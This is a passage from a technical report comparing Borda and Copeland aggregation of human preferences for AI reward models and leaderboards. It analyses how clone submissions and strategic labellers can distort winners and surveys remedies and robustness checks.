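Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, enforce the conditions directly. They add an adjustment to each option's linear reward and require the totals to agree with every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as possible. If the majority preferences contain a cycle, they drop enough of those preferences to break it. A linear program then finds the smallest adjustments. The resulting rewards satisfy unanimity and all three majority conditions for any set of preferences.

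The adjustments apply only to particular answers, so only the linear part can score new ones. A second version of the program therefore also penalizes the linear part for pairs it gets wrong. Nasipuri and colleagues tested it on rankings from a project in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. In tests on 500 groups at a time, the linear part reversed 1.39% of the unanimous and majority preferences, compared with 17.51% for a linear Bradley-Terry model, and fitting took about 12 minutes instead of 50. But both reversal rates were measured on the same preferences the programs had to fit. With 768 features for 2,000 statements, a close fit may not carry over to new answers.

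### Methods that aim for the Copeland winner

The simplest way to get Copeland rewards is to fit the reward model to the majority's choice in each pair. This requires almost no change to existing training, but each pair needs enough raters, all pairs need roughly equal weight, and the reward model must be flexible. Xiao and colleagues support the method with a proof about the resulting order, but the proof doesn't establish that people would prefer the chatbot's answers.

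We can also train a model that takes two answers and predicts p(i,j) without giving each answer a number. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that we can calculate either Borda or Copeland scores from these predictions, so changing the rule doesn't require retraining. A Copeland score would still be sensitive to small prediction errors when p(i,j) is near one half, and calculating it requires a list of rival answers.

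For linear rewards, Ge and colleagues propose a rule called Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It uses Copeland scores to fill the ranking from the top, giving each place to the highest-scoring remaining option that some linear reward could put there without violating a unanimous preference. The Copeland winner therefore comes first whenever such a reward can put it there. The rule also follows the majority ranking if one exists and a linear reward can produce it.

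This rule may have to solve on the order of K² linear programs for K options, whereas Nasipuri and colleagues solve one. It also returns nothing if no linear reward fits all the unanimous preferences, a case that Ge and colleagues exclude by assuming that each voter's ranking comes from a linear reward. Nasipuri and colleagues compare the two methods only in theory, so we have no error rate for the Copeland rule to compare with their method's 1.39%.

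Their own program can use Copeland scores to break cycles, though it isn't designed to find the Copeland winner. One quick method they suggest sorts the options by number of majority defeats, fewest first, and drops every majority preference that contradicts this order. If there are no ties, this is the Copeland order. The program still doesn't guarantee that the Copeland winner gets the highest reward, because after those preferences are dropped, an option that beats it may no longer be required to rank below any other option.

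## Checking whether the winner depends on the list of options or on strategy

Both scores compare an option with the other options on the list, so changing the list can change the winner even if nobody changes their mind about any pair. In the five-option example from earlier sections, D comes last under both scores. But if we remove D, E replaces B as the Borda winner, by 0.590 to 0.587, and A and E tie for first place under Copeland.

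Under Copeland, a Condorcet winner still wins whichever losers we remove. Adding or removing an option that every member of the Smith set beats also leaves the Copeland winner unchanged, because all the members' scores change by the same amount. Borda guarantees neither result, because the leading options may beat the same loser by different margins.

### Entering the same option more than once

Options are clones if every voter ranks them next to each other, in any order. Independence of clones, a criterion Nicolaus Tideman introduced in 1987, requires that adding a clone change neither the other options' chances of winning nor the chance that some member of the clone group wins. In a preference matrix, an exact copy of an option has the same probabilities as the original against every other option, and a probability of one half against the original.

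Both scores fail this criterion. Suppose that in the five-option example, E is on the list three times:

| | Copeland | Borda |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3 + 3 · 0 = 3 | (0.52 + 0.53 + 0.55 + 3 · 0.20) / 6 = 0.367 |
| **B** | 2 + 3 · 0 = 2 | (0.48 + 0.80 + 0.80 + 3 · 0.48) / 6 = 0.587 |
| **C** | 1 + 3 · 1 = 4 | (0.47 + 0.20 + 0.60 + 3 · 0.55) / 6 = 0.487 |
| **D** | 0 + 3 · 1 = 3 | (0.45 + 0.20 + 0.40 + 3 · 0.60) / 6 = 0.475 |
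| **Each E** | 2 + 2 · 1/2 = 3 | (0.80 + 0.52 + 0.45 + 0.40 + 2 · 0.50) / 6 = 0.528 |

The Copeland winner changes from A to C because C beats E and now gets three points for it. B is still the Borda winner.

If A is on the list three times instead, the Borda winner changes:

| | Copeland | Borda |
|---|---|---|
| **Each A** | 3 + 2 · 1/2 = 4 | (0.52 + 0.53 + 0.55 + 0.20 + 2 · 0.50) / 6 = 0.467 |
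| **B** | 2 + 3 · 0 = 2 | (3 · 0.48 + 0.80 + 0.80 + 0.48) / 6 = 0.587 |
| **C** | 2 + 3 · 0 = 2 | (3 · 0.47 + 0.20 + 0.60 + 0.55) / 6 = 0.460 |
| **D** | 1 + 3 · 0 = 1 | (3 · 0.45 + 0.20 + 0.40 + 0.60) / 6 = 0.425 |
| **E** | 1 + 3 · 1 = 4 | (3 · 0.80 + 0.52 + 0.45 + 0.40) / 6 = 0.628 |

E overtakes B, as it did in the earlier example where A met B and E three times as often as the other pairs met. Under Copeland, E ties with the three copies of A. Copying an option has the same effect as giving it more weight in the weighted Borda score from the section on regret. With enough copies of A, the Borda order of the other options depends only on how well they do against A.

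Exact copies therefore mostly help the options that beat them. Someone who wants an option to win under Borda can help it more by adding slightly worse copies of it. Suppose 65% of voters prefer X to Y. If we add a copy of Y that everyone ranks directly below Y, X's Borda score stays at 0.65, but Y's rises from 0.35 to (0.35 + 1)/2 = 0.675, so Y wins. Even if 90% prefer X, nine such copies are enough. *Cloning in Elections* (2014) proves that cloning can make any losing option win under Borda if voters happen to order the clones in a helpful way, unless every voter ranks that option below the same other option.

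Copeland limits this trick. If there are no ties, a worse copy of Y gives one point to Y, but also one to every option that beats Y, so Y can overtake only options that it beats. In the five-option example, two worse copies of E would raise E from 2 points to 4, ahead of A's 3, but C beats E, so it would also rise to 4.

### Lucky copies on AI leaderboards

Exact copies can also help their owner when there are few votes. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies websites such as Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), which ranks AI models by their scores in a Bradley-Terry model fitted to users' votes.

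The analysis assumes that this method suits the data, meaning that each AI model has one true quality and every vote follows the Bradley-Terry model. Every pair gets the same number of votes, so the ranking is also a Borda ranking, by the theorem in the previous section. Each company wants one of its models to come first on some leaderboard, such as the one for models with public weights.

A copy of a model gets its own votes, so it has its own chance of a lucky score. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the higher of two copies' scores is on average 0.56 standard errors above the true value, and the highest of five is 1.16 above. A copy also gives every model a new competitor, which can help or hurt the company that submitted it. Hays and colleagues prove that the effect of this new competitor becomes small when there are many models and many votes per pair. In a large enough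 arena, a company therefore gains from submitting another copy of any model with a reasonable chance of winning, unless the company is almost certain to win already. For example, if ten companies each enter one equally good model, each company wins 10% of the time. If one of them enters five copies instead, it wins 5/14, or 36%, of the time.

A simulation estimated the effect in practice by treating Arena's published scores from January 1, 2026 as the models' true qualities and generating new votes. Some models rose seven or more places with a single extra copy. The gains were largest on specialized leaderboards such as coding, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair on average and many models with similar scores. Models at the very top or bottom gained almost nothing.

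Hays and colleagues propose a remedy called You-Rank-We-Rank. Each company ranks its own entries, and the site caps each entry's score at the lowest score among the entries the company ranked above it. If a company submits two copies, and the one it ranks first scores 1,480 while the other scores 1,495, both end up with 1,480. The company's best result is always the score of the copy it ranked first, so a second copy gives it no extra chance of a lucky score. The method works without identifying which entries are copies.

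The guarantee is approximate because a company can still gain a little by doing something other than submitting each distinct model once. With enough models and votes, that gain is small whatever rankings the companies provide. If those rankings are correct, the adjustment also never increases the largest error in any model's score. In the simulations, submitting copies brought almost no benefit on average, although a few models still rose by up to about two places. The adjusted ranking was also closer to the true one, even when companies made moderate mistakes in ranking their own models.

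Companies may have a reason to rank their models dishonestly, though. Suppose a company's best model is closed, but a slightly weaker one with public weights could win the leaderboard for open-weight models. If the company ranks the closed model first and that model gets a low score by chance, the open-weight model's score would be lowered too. Making the adjustment separately within each leaderboard removes this incentive, but two models could then appear in different orders on different leaderboards. Companies might also submit copies of a model one after another, ranking each new copy first, until one gets a high score.

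### Copies that matter even with unlimited votes

With unlimited votes, all copies of a model would get the same score, so no copy could gain an advantage by luck. The clone effects in the five-option example would remain, because those tables use the true probabilities. These effects arise because the options don't fit on a single scale, so the order of B and E depends on which rivals they face. If strong stochastic transitivity holds, as in a Bradley-Terry model, copies can't reverse the true Borda order of two options, because the better one does at least as well against every rival.

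Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that adding near-copies of answers to the training data can change which answers a reward model scores highest. They had a language model write descriptions of Paris and play three types of reader, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original descriptions gave the highest average reward to those that focused on romance. After they added near-copies of some descriptions, those that focused on art came first. The experiment used only one prompt and simulated readers, so we can't infer from it how often this happens with real training data.

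To fix this, Procaccia and colleagues give similar answers less weight. They represent each answer as a point in a space and weight it by the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other answer. If we add a near-copy of an answer, the two split roughly the weight that the original had, and the other weights change little. They prove that the fitted rewards also change little if people value similar answers similarly and there are enough comparisons of every pair. When they repeated the Paris experiment with these weights, the average rewards for the three topics stayed roughly the same.

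Neither remedy solves the other problem. If A is on the list three times, ranking the three copies doesn't stop them from helping E overtake B. If a site gives three copies less weight as opponents but lists them separately, their owner still has three chances of a lucky score.

### Voting against a strong rival

Voters can also change the winner by misreporting their preferences. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that if a rule picks a single winner from ranked ballots, at least three options can win, and no one voter always decides the result, then some voter will sometimes gain by submitting a dishonest ballot. With any fixed tie-break, both Borda and Copeland meet these conditions.

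The obvious way to manipulate Borda is to rank the strongest rival last. Suppose a voter likes X best and Y second best. An honest ballot gives X one more point than Y, but if the voter moves Y to last place among the K options, X gets K − 1 more points than Y. According to *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021), the French Academy of Sciences tried Borda's method but gave it up because of this weakness. Borda replied, "My scheme is intended for only honest men."

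In the five-option example, suppose 14% of voters rank E first and B second. If they all move B to last place, B's Borda score falls from 0.640 to 0.535, and E wins with 0.5425. Labellers who answer one comparison at a time can have the same effect by voting against B whenever it appears. Since reward models can rank answers by Borda score, Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that labellers may have a reason to do this.

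The trick can backfire if both sides use it. Suppose 51 voters rank four options X, Y, Z, W and 49 rank them Y, X, Z, W. If each side moves the other's favorite to last place, the 51 ballots become X, Z, W, Y and the 49 become Y, Z, W, X. Z then wins under Borda with 200 points, against 153 for X and 147 for Y. Yet every voter prefers X and Y to Z. Copeland would still pick X, which beats each rival by 51 to 49.

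Copeland is harder to manipulate this way because a lie matters only if it changes the result of a pair. Moving B to last place on 14% of the ballots in the five-option example doesn't reverse any majority, so A remains the Copeland winner. But the same voters could gain from a different lie. If 3% of all voters dishonestly put B above E, B beats E 51 to 49 and ties with A at three wins. If the tie-break is the Borda score, B wins, and these voters get their second choice instead of A.

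Voters can also take away a Condorcet winner's lead under Copeland. Those who prefer X to the Condorcet winner W already rank X higher, so they can't help X in that comparison. But they can rank W below a third option, so that W loses to it. W is then no longer a Condorcet winner, and X may win instead.

### How often and how easily it works

*Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026) compares rules by how often some group of voters could gain by changing its ballots while everyone else votes honestly. In its model, a share θ of voters hold the same ranking and the rest choose rankings at random. Each rule has a threshold for θ. In large electorates, a group that could gain almost always exists below the threshold and almost never above it, so rules with lower thresholds are more resistant to manipulation.

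| Options | Borda | Copeland | Black's rule | Nanson and Baldwin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | Depends on the tie-break | 25% | 14% |
| 5 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 20% |
| 10 | 73% | 25% | 25% | 23% |

The 25% threshold comes from counting the voters who rank W, the top option in the shared ranking, above both of any two rivals. On average, a third of the random voters do, so the total share is θ + (1 − θ)/3, which is more than half if θ is above one quarter. Voters who prefer the first rival to W then can't make W lose to the second, because more than half of the voters are outside that group and rank W above both. W therefore remains the Condorcet winner. Borda's threshold is (K − 2)/(K + 1), which approaches 100% as the list grows, because each added option lets voters put more points between a favorite and its strongest rival.

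Durand tested the model on rankings derived from Netflix users' ratings and on ballots from real elections. With five options, the order of the rules by vulnerability was close to the predicted order in both datasets. In the Netflix data, Borda was about as vulnerable as Black's rule with three options, but became more vulnerable than both Black's rule and Copeland as the number of options grew. These results measure only the opportunity for strategic voting, since a real group would also need to know how others will vote and coordinate its own ballots.

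Favardin, Lepelley and Serais (2002), in *Borda rule, Copeland method and strategic manipulation*, also found Borda significantly more vulnerable than Copeland to a single dishonest voter when there are three options. Both became less vulnerable as the number of voters increased.

A voter can manipulate an election without seeing everyone's ballot. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) trained more than 100,000 neural networks to vote strategically in simulated committees of 5 to 21 voters. The networks learned to gain by manipulating Borda even when they knew only which option won each pair. Black's rule was also easy to manipulate, apparently because it falls back on Borda. Holliday and colleagues didn't test Copeland.

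Finding the best set of dishonest Borda ballots for a group of voters can be computationally hard, but this offers little protection against strategic voting in practice. *An Empirical Study of Borda Manipulation* (2010) found the best manipulation quickly in many elections. It also mentions strategic voting in Kiribati, which used a variant of Borda to choose its presidential candidates in 1991.

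Limiting which rankings voters may submit can make Borda safe from strategic voting, but the limit has to be severe. *Non-manipulable domains for the Borda count* studies sets of permitted rankings varied enough to meet a condition called richness. Among these sets, Borda is safe under every tie-break only if the set consists of one ranking and its rotations, such as ABC, BCA and CAB, the three rankings that produced the first majority cycle in this report. A voter whose true ranking is ABC then can't move B to last place without also moving A down.

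Dishonest labellers are also a problem for methods that learn a separate reward function for each labeller. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in the worst case, a single labeller can make the result of one such method almost arbitrarily bad by pretending to care strongly about a feature that doesn't matter to anyone. But if a method is designed so that labellers can never gain by lying, its worst-case average utility with k labellers is at most 1/k of the best possible.

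Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore propose a compromise that uses the median of the labellers' estimated weights for each feature, because one extreme report can't move a median far. Under certain assumptions about the available policies and the data, labellers gain little by lying, and the result approaches the best possible as the numbers of labellers and comparisons grow. The method requires knowing who gave each answer and enough answers from each person. It is designed for labellers who care how the final model behaves, which may not include those who only want to be paid.

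### Four checks before announcing a winner

Before collecting comparisons, we should fix a reference set by deciding which options count towards the scores and how much weight each one gets. We can then score new options against this set without changing the other options' scores. To treat members of the set and new options alike, we average over the whole set and count a member's comparison with itself as one half. If the set becomes outdated, we should replace it on a date chosen in advance, not after seeing which options would benefit.

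Near-duplicate options can be merged by pooling their comparisons with each rival and ignoring the comparisons between them. This removes their extra weight as opponents and gives whoever submitted them an average score instead of the score of the luckiest copy. Two options are candidates for merging if they look alike and have similar results against every other option. Their direct comparison is a poor test of similarity, because everyone may prefer the original to a slightly worse copy. For written answers, similar wording isn't enough either, since one wrong number can ruin an otherwise identical answer.

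**Remove each option in turn.** For the five-option example, the results are:

| Option removed | Copeland winner | Borda winner | Borda runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | B (0.640) | E (0.543) |
| A | B and C tie | B (0.693) | E (0.457) |
| B | A and C tie | E (0.550) | C (0.540) |
| C | A and E tie | B (0.587) | E (0.573) |
| D | A and E tie | E (0.590) | B (0.587) |
| E | A | B (0.693) | A (0.533) |

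A is first or tied for first under Copeland on every list that includes it. B loses its Borda lead only when D is missing, and then by so little that sampling error could easily reverse the result. We can test the labellers the same way, by leaving out one person, or one group with a shared interest, at a time. If the winner changes, we should look more closely at the answers we left out, although an honest minority can change the winner as easily as a dishonest one.

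The report should name the winner under both scores, how close each result was, and which removals change it. In the five-option example, A is the Copeland winner with three wins out of four, each with at most 55% of the vote. B is the Borda winner, with 0.640 to E's 0.543, but its lead over E depends on keeping D on the list.
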